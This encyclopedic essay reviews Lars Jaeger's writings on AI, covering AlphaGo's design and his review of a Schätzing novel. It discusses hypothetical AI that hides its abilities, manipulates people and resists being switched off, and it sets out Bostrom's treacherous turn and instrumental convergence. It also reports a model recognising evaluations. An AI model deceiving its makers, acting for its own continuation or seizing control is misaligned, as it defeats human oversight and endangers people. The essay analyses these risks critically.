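# Lars Jaeger's essays on artificial intelligence and superintelligence

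## Who Lars Jaeger was and where the essays appeared

Lars Jaeger (1969–2024) was a Swiss-German physicist, hedge fund manager and science writer. From the mid-2010s he wrote, mostly for German-speaking readers, about technologies he expected to change society, including artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computers and genetic engineering. His essays on AI are short commentaries for the general public. They tend to start with something in the news, such as a board game match, a bestselling novel or a government plan, and then discuss how intelligent machines might affect politics, war and the standing of human beings.

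### Physics, finance and books

Jaeger studied physics and philosophy in Bonn and at the École Polytechnique in Paris, then took a doctorate in theoretical physics at the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher in nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems in which effects are not proportional to causes. In some of these systems, called chaotic, a tiny difference at the start grows until long-range prediction fails.

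Several of Jaeger's papers from the 1990s concern a problem close to machine learning. The problem is to work out which equations produced a long series of noisy measurements from a chaotic system. One method is to write down a family of candidate equations and search for the one with the lowest value of a "cost function", a number that grows as the fit between equations and data gets worse. A 1997 paper in the journal *Physica D* proposed a better cost function for noisy chaotic data. Programmers train neural networks on the same principle, so Jaeger came to AI knowing more of the relevant mathematics than most science writers do.

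In 1997 he left research for finance and joined Olsen & Associates, a quantitative research firm in Zurich. He co-founded a hedge fund business that merged into the investment firm Partners Group in 2001, and worked there as a partner for eight years. In 2010 he founded Alternative Beta Partners, named after a term he had coined in 2003 with the finance researchers Bill Fung and David Hsieh. "Alternative beta" is the part of a hedge fund's return that comes from taking on known kinds of risk rather than from the manager's skill. Jaeger held that it was the more important part. If that is right, a product that follows fixed rules can copy much of what a fund does at a lower price, and the industry began to sell such products in 2007.

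Jaeger's first popular book, *Die Naturwissenschaften*, a history of science, came out in September 2014, and a book on science and spirituality followed in 2016. Jaeger (2017) laid out scenarios for coming technologies in *Supermacht Wissenschaft* ("Superpower Science"), subtitled "Our future between heaven and hell". Later books covered quantum technology (2018), the social upheaval he expected from new technologies (2019), climate policy (2021) and the mathematician Emmy Noether (2022). He wrote *Where Is Science Leading Us?* (2024) with Michel Dacorogna.

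Two more books were due in 2024 or 2025, one on nuclear fusion and one on AI. Jaeger died on 21 June 2024, and it is unclear whether the AI book appeared. If he had finished it, it would have been his first book solely about AI, and it could have covered ChatGPT and its successors. Without it, readers have to piece together his argument from the essays and the passages on AI in his earlier books.

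### The blog and other outlets

Jaeger posted about every two weeks on a personal website. AI was one of many subjects, along with the bitcoin crash, the cost of renewable energy and the "invisible hand" of the market. The tone could be combative. Jaeger accused the philosopher Richard David Precht of "Nonsensical Arguments" in the title of one post from the Covid pandemic. Jaeger also repeatedly complained that the press neglects science. The essay on the game of Go opens with this complaint, and another post is titled "What the news papers do not tell us".

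The blog appeared in German and English, and its archive has some posts in both languages. The English title can be a loose translation of the German. Around 2021, Jaeger posted an essay on capitalism and climate policy. Its German title refers to the old dogma that the free market can shape (*gestalten*) everything optimally, where the English title has "controls everything optimally". A critic who objected to the word "controls" would be objecting to the translation. The AI essays call for the same caution, because their English keeps German habits, such as the low opening quotation mark and the phrase "the author of these lines" in place of "I". Their arguments can safely be attributed to Jaeger, but it is less safe to attribute individual word choices to him.

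Jaeger also published regularly on SciLogs, the blog platform of the German science site Spektrum.de. His articles for other publications are harder to trace, but one on controlled nuclear fusion appeared in the *International Journal for Nuclear Power* in 2020.

Jaeger also presented the same material to other audiences in talks. His *Selected presentations and Interviews* lists an appearance at a health industry conference in Lucerne in March 2019, under the heading "Future Trends – Brave New World", and a lecture to a humanist circle in Nuremberg on "Superpower Science" with "some spiritual consideration". A Bavarian television channel interviewed him about energy and climate in March 2022.

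### The essays on artificial intelligence

Five posts are about AI, judging by their text or title. The first, Jaeger's *One seemingly small step for mankind, one giant leap for artificial intelligence*, discusses the computer program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Jaeger dates the decisive win to 12 March 2016 and complains about the next day's newspapers, so the essay dates from the middle of that month.

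The next essay came more than two years later. In *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, Jaeger reviewed a thriller by the German novelist Frank Schätzing in which an AI outgrows its makers. The review dates from between April and September 2018. The novel came out on 24 April 2018, according to the German broadcaster DW in *Frank Schätzing creates an AI dystopia in latest thriller* (2018), and the review announces Jaeger's own book on quantum technology as "to appear in September 2018".

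Three posts on AI policy followed within about half a year. The earliest was "Towards global leadership in Artificial Intelligence – The view of the German government". According to de.digital (2018), a German government website, the federal cabinet adopted key points for a national AI strategy on 18 July 2018. The strategy was to secure "leading global excellence" in research, development and use, and Jaeger's title echoes that phrase. In the blog's archive, the post sits between the Schätzing review and a post on the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, which the Swedish academy announced that October.

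The other two posts can also be dated by their order in the archive. Jaeger listed a post comparing China and Germany between one for the fiftieth anniversary of the physicist Lise Meitner's death, on 27 October 2018, and one on the first gene-edited babies, whose birth became known in late November. The German government adopted its full AI strategy on 15 November, between those dates. De.digital's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* explains the economic reasoning with a forecast in a study for the economics ministry that AI would add about €32 billion to German manufacturing output over five years, a third of the sector's growth. The last of the three posts discusses proposals by the European Commission's expert group on AI. It comes after a post on the beginning of 2019 and just before one on the World Economic Forum, which met that January.

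| Essay | Date | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *One seemingly small step for mankind, one giant leap for artificial intelligence* | Mid-March 2016 | Full, in English |
| *The Tyranny of the Butterfly* | Between late April and September 2018 | Full, in English |
| *Towards global leadership in Artificial Intelligence* | Probably between July and October 2018 | Title only |
| *With artificial intelligence to the top of the world* | Probably November 2018 | Title only |
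| *The discussion about shaping technological progress using the example of artificial intelligence* | Probably January 2019 | Title only |

A post's title gives its subject and sometimes what prompted it, but not Jaeger's opinion. A post titled "Towards global leadership" could endorse the German plan or strongly criticize it.

These five are probably not all of Jaeger's essays on AI. The archive runs to eighteen pages, typically with ten titles each, and other posts from the same months cover related topics without mentioning AI. In 2018 Jaeger wrote on "How we are being digitally manipulated" and on the "Silicon Valley Dream" of technological omnipotence. He also wrote on the abuse of technologies by authoritarian states. All five essays predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the latest by almost four years.

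The Go essay and the Schätzing review are journalism. Jaeger thought the public was paying too little attention to advances in technology and wrote to change that, so the essays' alarm is partly deliberate. At the end of the review, he welcomes "whatever it takes to develop a general awareness" of how dramatically technology is advancing. He praises the novel because it "shakes up" its readers, though he has just called its plot far-fetched. Neither essay contains any mathematics, despite Jaeger's training, and both give few references. The Go essay cites one outside document, an appeal by AI researchers, and the review mostly cites Jaeger's own books, so their factual claims need checking against other records.

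### The basic terms

Machine learning means building programs that improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. An older tradition in AI uses explicit "if this, then that" rules, which work well where experts can state what they know. They work badly for tasks like telling cats from dogs in photographs, because nobody can write down the rules that people use. In machine learning, the programmer supplies thousands of photographs labeled with the right answers and a procedure for getting closer to those answers.

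A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training. Each unit receives some numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, or "weight", *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a simple function *f* and sends the output on to other units:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

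Here *b* is a constant that shifts the point at which the unit responds. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the answers. Training compares the network's output with the correct one, measures the error with a cost function of the kind Jaeger worked on as a physicist, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After very many repetitions, the network often gives good answers for examples outside its training data too. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaGo's developers began this way, by having a neural network find patterns in 150,000 games between good human players until it could predict moves.

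Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each passing its output to the next. In image recognition, the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. "Deep" refers to the number of layers, not depth of understanding. Jaeger uses the term more loosely, for the "complex structures of neural networks" in general.

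Jaeger uses "weak AI" for systems that solve specific problems and "strong AI" for systems that think creatively and solve problems as humans do. The examples of weak AI in the Go essay include recognising patterns, processing language, playing chess and searching large, disordered collections of data. In 2016 Jaeger judged that weak AI had made significant progress but that strong AI had so far fallen short of what was promised.

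He presents this as the usual distinction among computer scientists, but the philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980, used them differently. For Searle, "strong AI" was the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind, and "weak AI" was the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds. His distinction concerns understanding and consciousness, while Jaeger's concerns what a machine can do and whether it does it creatively. Jaeger also discusses consciousness in the Schätzing review, where he treats the question of whether a machine, however intelligent, can be aware of itself as a separate philosophical problem. His definitions also combine the range of problems a machine can solve with how closely its methods resemble human thought, so a program that solved every kind of problem by methods entirely unlike human thought would fit neither.

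Superintelligence goes a step further and greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word. *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of his 2014 book, considers what would happen if people built such a machine. Breadth is the important part of the definition, since a computer that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is still weak AI. Jaeger takes the word from the plot of Schätzing's novel, in which the superintelligence also takes technological progress "into its own hands, leaving man behind". This claim about control does not follow from the definition, because a machine could surpass people in nearly every field while people still made the decisions.

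## Machine learning and the step from weak to strong AI

In the Go essay, Jaeger asks whether machine learning might lead from weak AI to strong AI. He was prompted by a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 between the program AlphaGo and the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, made AlphaGo. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory.

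### The argument of the Go essay

Jaeger argues roughly as follows:

1. Go has vastly more possible positions than chess, so brute-force search, which means choosing a move by calculating as many possible continuations as computing power allows, is no use.
2. The best human players rely on intuition instead. AlphaGo beat one of them, and it too plays "according to inspiration and intuition".
3. Some of its moves astonished experts and showed their worth only 50 moves later, so they can "by no means be the result of pure computing power".
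4. AlphaGo's neural networks follow the architecture of the brain and learn as people do. Jaeger is "tempted" to call them living.
5. Creative thinking is the mark of strong AI, so strong AI may be taking shape.

Jaeger makes firm claims about how AlphaGo worked, which readers could check because DeepMind had published the details in the journal *Nature* that January. On strong AI, he only asks whether "perhaps finally a new technological development towards strong AI" is under way. He adds that the Go experts are impressed, then moves on to data, surveillance and weapons without answering the question.

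Jaeger is right about the size of Go. In Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch gives the usual estimates. A chess player has about 35 options per turn and a game lasts about 80 moves, which makes 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible games. A Go player has about 250 options per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes about 10³⁶⁰ possible games, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

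But the chess number is also far beyond any computer, so chess programs do not calculate every possible move to the end either. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked a limited distance ahead and then scored the positions it reached with a formula that its programmers had written. It examined 200 million positions a second. At that rate, a program that checked every option for three minutes would get almost seven moves ahead in chess, counting each player's moves separately, and between four and five in Go. (Real chess programs get much further by skipping lines that cannot matter.)

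Scoring positions was the harder problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go players talk about "light" and "heavy" shapes and about *aji*, the latent possibilities in a group of stones, and nobody had managed to turn such ideas into a formula. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer said in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that a little built-in knowledge is enough for a strong chess program, but not for Go. DeepMind used machine learning to supply the missing knowledge.

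### How AlphaGo chose a move

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo, a program that combines two main neural networks with tree search.

The "policy network" takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained this network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from real games. On positions outside the training data, its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind reinforced the moves that had led to wins. The improved copy generated another 30 million positions, which DeepMind used to train the "value network". This second network estimates who will win from a given position.

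The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, tries out lines of play many thousands of times before each move. Every try starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves. *Q* is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and it starts at 0. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The score therefore favours moves that have done well, but it also favours moves that the search has rarely tried, especially if the policy network gives them a high probability.

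In an invented position with *c* set to 1, the policy network gives move A 60%, move B 4%, and the rest thinly to other moves, which this example ignores. The first 25 tries all go to A and average 0.08, a nearly even game. A's score is now 0.08 + 0.60 × 5/26, or about 0.195. B's is 0 + 0.04 × 5/1, or 0.20, so the next try goes to B.

AlphaGo evaluates the position after B in two ways. Suppose the value network estimates it at 0.4, and a smaller, faster program plays the game out to the end and AlphaGo's side wins, which counts as 1. AlphaGo takes the average, 0.7, and soon tries B again. If B's average later settles at 0.3, B will have received about 900 of the first 1,000 tries. AlphaGo plays the move with the most tries, so it plays B, even though the policy network had given A fifteen times B's probability.

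### Calculation and intuition

Jaeger describes AlphaGo's networks, its training on human games and its self-play, but he leaves out the search. A reader of the essay would think that AlphaGo chose its moves by intuition alone. In January, two months before the match, Scientific American had already described the program as deep neural networks combined with a search technique. Joachim Buhmann, who led the machine learning institute at ETH Zurich, described the mixture better than Jaeger does in the World Economic Forum's *How can you teach a machine to think?* (2016), crediting enormous computing power "combined with a kind of clever learning".

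The word "intuition" suits part of the system. The policy network makes quick judgments that come from practice and that nobody can spell out as rules. DeepMind's paper also supports Jaeger against the claim that AlphaGo is just a faster Deep Blue. In its match against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It chose them better and judged them more precisely, an approach the paper calls "perhaps closer to how humans play". According to Scientific American, running the program on a network of 1,200 processors improved it only marginally.

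DeepMind later measured how much the search contributed. Its 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* introduced AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned entirely from self-play. The paper uses Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. When AlphaGo Zero's network simply played the move it rated highest, with no lookahead, its rating was 3,055, just below the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. The trained network alone was a very strong player, but it needed search to surpass the best humans.

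This undermines Jaeger's inference from the moves that paid off 50 moves later. Searching every continuation could not have found such a move, since 50 moves of Go allow about 10¹²⁰ continuations, but AlphaGo's kind of calculation could have. The value network learned from the final results of games, and the fast playouts run to the end of the game, so both estimate a move's distant effects without listing every sequence of moves in between.

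AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, the most famous of the surprising moves, is also the worst fit for Jaeger's account. Commentators at first took it for a mistake. Cade Metz's *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (*Wired*, 2016) reports that the program had put the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand. The part of AlphaGo that imitated human intuition rated the move very low, but AlphaGo played it because the search and the value network rated it highly, much as with move B in the example above. The move was both new and good, which is a reasonable standard for creativity in a game. But AlphaGo found it by departing from human intuition, while Jaeger writes that the software "imitates human behavior and his creativity explicitly".

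AlphaGo's objective also differed from a person's. It maximized the probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty. Koch thought few people would make that choice. The comparison with the brain is also loose, since artificial neural networks are only distant descendants of brain circuits. AlphaGo trained by playing millions of games against a copy of itself, which no human can do.

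### Lee's chances and the newspapers

Jaeger writes that "the best human player appeared to have no chance". Lee had expected to win 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1, and outside experts such as Schaeffer also predicted that he would win. After three games he was 3–0 down and had lost the match. Jaeger is describing this moment, when "no chance" was a natural thing to write. Lee won the fourth game the next day, 13 March. AlphaGo won the fifth, and Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* gives the final result as 4–1, with every game ending in resignation.

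Jaeger does not mention the game that Lee won, which matters for the argument. AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability to Lee's 78th move. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote on Twitter that the program went wrong on its reply, but that its value network still showed a win probability of about 70% until around move 87. AlphaGo's learned evaluation was therefore badly wrong for several moves, and the search did not correct it. A player who could find that weakness had some chance, but not for long. In May 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Jaeger also calls Lee the "world champion", but Go had no single title of that kind, and Koch more carefully placed Lee among the top three players.

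Jaeger's complaint that newspapers "took little or no notice" is about 13 March, a Sunday, and the stories he says they preferred are mostly Swiss. It may be true of the papers he read that day, but it is wrong about the press in general. On the same date the chess site ChessBase ran a report by Albert Silver (2016), *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol*, which called the match "history in the making". Nine days later *Slate* published *Be Like Lee* (2016), on what people could learn from Lee. In June the World Economic Forum article, which interviews two computer scientists from Jaeger's own city of Zurich, said that AlphaGo had "dominated the headlines this spring". It reported 313 million Google hits for AlphaGo, against about 29 million for Roger Federer, Switzerland's most famous athlete. Hit counts are a crude measure, but a gap this large suggests that the story was not neglected.

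### Strong AI since 2016

Buhmann accepted that AlphaGo was a milestone, but "in a very limited, artificial field". He argued that real intelligence means deciding under great uncertainty, and a game removes most of it. Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. By Jaeger's own definitions, AlphaGo was weak AI, since it solved one specific problem. Jaeger asked whether the same methods would lead beyond weak AI.

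Jaeger had written that computer chess was no longer a big research topic because scientists expected few new insights from it. In December 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used one learning method to master chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go from the rules alone. Grandmasters took an interest in its chess because it gave up pieces for long-term advantages that older programs undervalued. Learning worked as well for chess as it did for Go, which is more evidence that the difference between Jaeger's two kinds of program came from their design rather than from the games.

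The larger change came with language models, which learn to predict text and can then write, translate, program and answer questions. Developers train the leading ones in two stages that resemble AlphaGo's. The models first imitate human examples, and then reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to a successful result. Jaeger returned to AI around 2020 in *Key technology Artificial Intelligence*, but that essay is about AI and big data in society and opens with privacy and surveillance. The English post titles in his archive from late 2021 to January 2023 mention neither ChatGPT nor language models. *What we can expect from 2023* came out soon after ChatGPT's release and puts climate first among the decisive long-term topics.

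By 2026 there was much better evidence on his question than a board game could give. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than a suitably scaled square grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Checking arrangements by brute force could not have settled the conjecture, because it is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so the model needed an argument that mathematicians had failed to find in 80 years.

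Jaeger defined strong AI as intelligence that "performs acts of creative thinking" and solves problems as humans do. The Erdős result makes it hard to deny that AI meets the creative part of this definition, at least in mathematics. Anyone who called AlphaGo's 37th move creative has to say the same of a proof that solves a famous problem. The result is weaker evidence that AI solves problems as humans do, since researchers also choose which ideas are worth pursuing, throw out poor first drafts and recognize when a colleague has done better. Buhmann's objection from 2016 still has some force. A proof is either valid or not, much as a game of Go is won or lost, so a model can be trained on problems where success is clear. A model that is creative in mathematics could still be poor at more open-ended work, such as writing a research report, where there is no such clear test.

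## Superintelligence and the warnings about it

In the Go essay, Jaeger wondered whether machines might come to think creatively. Two years later he reviewed Frank Schätzing's novel *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* ("The Tyranny of the Butterfly"), in which a machine surpasses people altogether and destroys them. The hero, Luther Opoku, is a deputy sheriff in the Californian mountains who investigates the death of a biologist. According to the publisher's summary, companies in Silicon Valley are racing to build an ultra-intelligent computer that will solve humanity's major problems. One company, led by a brilliant programmer, builds a quantum computer ahead of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and its AI becomes a superintelligence. This leads to "gates" into parallel universes, and Opoku pursues arms dealers who breed cyborg dragonflies.

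### Four features of technological change

Despite his doubts about the plot, Jaeger thinks that the novel captures four real features of technological change:

1. Change is so fast that it overwhelms people mentally and emotionally. They no longer feel that they shape society and can only react, like Opoku, who lands in a new world without noticing at first.
2. Several upheavals are happening at once. For 250 years they came singly, Jaeger writes, but now they strengthen one another. In the novel, AI combines with quantum technology and genetic engineering to become a military threat.
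3. Modern technologies produce results that even experts cannot fully follow. Schätzing's AI does too, and in the end it hides its abilities from its makers.
4. The consequences are global. Schätzing's villains use the products of AI and genetic research in the civil war in South Sudan.

Jaeger offers little evidence for these claims beyond a novel, which can illustrate them but not support them. The history behind the claim about several upheavals at once is doubtful. Bell patented the telephone in 1876, Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879 and Benz patented a motor car in 1886, so people in the late nineteenth century also faced several new technologies at once. As an example of technologies that strengthen one another, Jaeger cited the "enormous possibilities" he saw for AI in quantum computers, but the language models that have since transformed the field run on conventional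 chips.

The claim about results that experts cannot follow holds up better, as AlphaGo's 37th move showed. But Jaeger treats an AI that hides what it can do as just a further step from an AI that nobody understands. A neural network can be hard to understand because it has millions of weights. To hide something "for strategic reasons", a program needs an aim and some representation of what its makers would do if they found out. AlphaGo baffled the commentators, but it hid nothing, and its developers could see its estimated chance of winning at every move.

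### From a clever machine to the end of mankind

Jaeger never sets out the argument for the danger in one place. Its steps are spread over the review, mixed with the plot:

| Step | In the novel | What Jaeger adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI surpasses humans in every respect | A company's AI evolves into a superintelligence | Calls this a possibility, with no method or date |
| It takes over its own development | The AI drives technological progress without people | Retells this without saying whether it could happen |
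| It hides its abilities | The AI conceals its power from its makers | Lists this under a real feature of technology, with no real case |
| It manipulates people | The AI manipulates people as it likes | Calls this a possibility, but does not say how it would work |
| It destroys them | Mankind ends in one of the scenarios | Calls this a possibility, with no motive or probability |

So Jaeger commits himself to very little. He writes that the story leaves the reader in awe at "the possibility" of such an AI, and a possibility can be one in two or one in a million. The number of steps makes the difference important. If each of the five has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each it is about 3%. (The sum is crude, since a superintelligence might destroy people without first hiding anything.)

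Jaeger also conflates two kinds of disaster. In his discussion of combined technologies, mankind ends because AI has become a military threat, which suggests people using it as a weapon. Near the end of the review, the AI itself manipulates and destroys us. Arms control might prevent the first disaster, but it would do little about a machine that has escaped everyone's control, including its builders'.

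Jaeger examines the physics of Schätzing's novel much more closely than he examines how a program could take over its own development. The novel's parallel universes come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. Quantum theory seems to imply that a cat whose life depends on the decay of an atom is both dead and alive until someone looks. Everett answered that both outcomes are real, each in its own world, and that the worlds develop separately from then on. Jaeger explains this at some length and then points out that nothing in one world can affect another, so nobody could walk through a gate between them as they do in the novel.

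### Bostrom's reasons for the same steps

Jaeger's review doesn't mention Bostrom, though he could have found reasons in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, available in German since 2014. By 2015 academics were debating the book in journals. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed it for *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

Bostrom starts from the power that intelligence brings. In a short essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominance to its brains rather than strong muscles or sharp teeth. The book compares our future position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on people.

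For the step in which an AI takes over its own development, Bostrom offers a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Once the AI does most of the work, every improvement also increases the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, growth is even faster, and Bostrom calls this an "intelligence explosion". But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two cancel out and the system improves only at a steady pace. The disagreement is about how recalcitrance behaves, which the formula does not determine.

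Bostrom expects an AI to hide its abilities because a weak AI has something to gain by cooperating. If its goals differ from those of its makers, and they can still switch it off, behaving well protects it until they no longer can. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of safety, especially if the AI can tell a test from real use. OpenAI's system card for its model GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports increased signs that the model recognizes evaluations. Schätzing's AI would need this ability, though a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily cheat on it.

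Bostrom thinks several skills would let a superintelligence gain power, including manipulating people, hacking and strategic planning. The last step of his argument, that it would destroy humanity, needs two more premises, which researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) explain in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that how intelligent a system is does not determine what it wants. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that very different final goals call for many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips could therefore wipe people out, without hating them, by using the materials and energy they need to live.

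As KIT states the conclusion, existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself "a serious possibility". KIT gives no probability, but it says more than Jaeger does about what would have to be true. The German publisher's description of Bostrom's book also gives a rough timeframe, "perhaps" within a human lifetime.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues against the idea of explosive growth. He says that improving machines in general means advancing the whole economy, which nearly all people and machines are already doing. A better chip, for example, requires factories, power stations, mines and thousands of suppliers as well as a clever design. On this view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past,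 but sees reasons to doubt an explosion in the recent trends of economic growth and hardware. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be high because so many things have to improve together.

This is a serious objection to the idea of an AI that surpasses humans within days or weeks. It is weaker against software improvements, because a better training method can make the same chips do more without new factories. It also does not rule out a slow loss of control, since an AI could become dangerous over decades of ordinary growth, though people would have longer to notice and respond.

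Bostrom also asks for more than Jaeger does. In the critical article *Superintelligence*, the AI developer Goertzel (2015) reports that Bostrom favours heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps limiting it to a small group of government-approved researchers. Such a drastic restriction on science needs a strong argument. Jaeger asks in the review only for more public awareness, which is easier to justify on the basis of a mere possibility.

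### Musk, Gates and Hawking

Jaeger appeals to authority instead of making an argument. He writes that the novel joins many sharp warnings about AI, "mainly from those who know most about it", meaning scientists and the entrepreneurs who invest in the technology. His two examples are Elon Musk and Bill Gates, but he doesn't quote either.

Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both given warnings about superintelligence. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) collects several. Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million for research on the danger. Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned" and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

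But neither Gates nor Musk is a good example of the people who know most about AI. Gates made his name in software, and Musk in rockets and electric cars. Musk had better access than most because he invested early in DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI, but he was a funder, not a researcher. He had also read Bostrom's book and recommended it on Twitter in 2014, so counting him and Bostrom as separate witnesses partly counts the same argument twice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, would have been a better choice. Alexander quotes his warning of "species-ending problems".

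Jaeger does not name the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died in March 2018 and whose warning was closest to Schätzing's plot. Hawking said in 2014 that AI would "take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate", and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. CIO's *Zeitgeist 2015* (2015), a report on a London conference, includes his prediction that computers will overtake humans within 100 years and his warning that people must make sure by then that the computers' goals match ours. Jaeger leaves out both this deadline and this condition. Hawking was a cosmologist, however, and some AI specialists disagreed with him. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Mark Bishop called him "simultaneously wrong and right" and denied that machines would ever enslave us.

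In another post from 2018, *Fantasies of technological omnipotence*, Jaeger himself distrusts technology investors and presents superintelligence as something that powerful people want. He writes that the investor Peter Thiel advocates strong AI "potentially far superior to humans", and calls the futurist Ray Kurzweil a pioneer of the "singularity utopia" of building a superintelligence. He warns that interests and ideologies always accompany new technologies, and doubts that even an expert can assess the implications of AI. If so, entrepreneurs' warnings about AI deserve as much suspicion as their enthusiasm for it. Jaeger's view of investors seems to depend on whether they agree with him. This post does not mention Bostrom or Hawking either.

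By 2026 the warnings came from people much better placed to judge the risk. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), he put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. His estimate is a personal judgment rather than a measurement.

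Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who are also AI researchers, take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. This fits a technology that has little effect until hospitals or ministries adopt it. It is less reassuring about an AI that acts against its makers' wishes, since its effects would not depend on adoption. The central disagreement is still how likely such a system is, and Jaeger cannot settle it by appealing to those who know most, because they disagree among themselves.

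### Can a machine be aware of itself?

Jaeger reports that Schätzing answers yes to the question of machine consciousness, but he gives no answer of his own. He is more cautious here than in the Go essay, where he felt tempted to call neural networks living.

"Awareness of itself" can mean that a machine represents facts about itself, such as that it is a program and that engineers can switch it off. It can also mean that the machine has experiences, so that being that machine feels like something. Koch, writing again in Scientific American, treats experience as quite different from intelligence. The danger in Schätzing's plot depends only on the machine representing facts about itself, because an AI could deceive its makers to stay switched on without feeling anything.

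Whether a computer could have experiences is still in dispute. Ruhr University Bochum's *Can Consciousness Exist in a Computer Simulation* (2024) presents the work of the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who looks for relevant differences between brains and computers. One is that a conventional computer moves data between separate memory and processing units, while a brain has no such division. If this difference in causal structure is relevant to consciousness, as Wiese suggests it could be, a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer might still lack experience. Philosophers who think that only the pattern of information processing matters would disagree, since a simulation can reproduce the pattern. Even if Wiese is right, engineers could build hardware that combines memory and processing, so his argument would not rule out all conscious machines.

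### The case for alarming fiction

Jaeger's hope that an alarming novel can alert the public is reasonable. Schätzing's earlier thriller *The Swarm* appeared in 18 languages, according to DW, and few philosophers reach an audience of that size. The new novel also has a bibliography for readers who want to learn more.

But Jaeger's opening paragraph works against this defence. He writes that most people sense huge forces at work in science without understanding them, and that this mixture "causes great anxiety and uncertainty". Novelists such as Dan Brown and Michael Crichton turn it into successful stories. If the public is already anxious but lacks knowledge, a more frightening story does not obviously help. A story about cyborg dragonflies from another universe, for example, may even lead people to look for the wrong danger.

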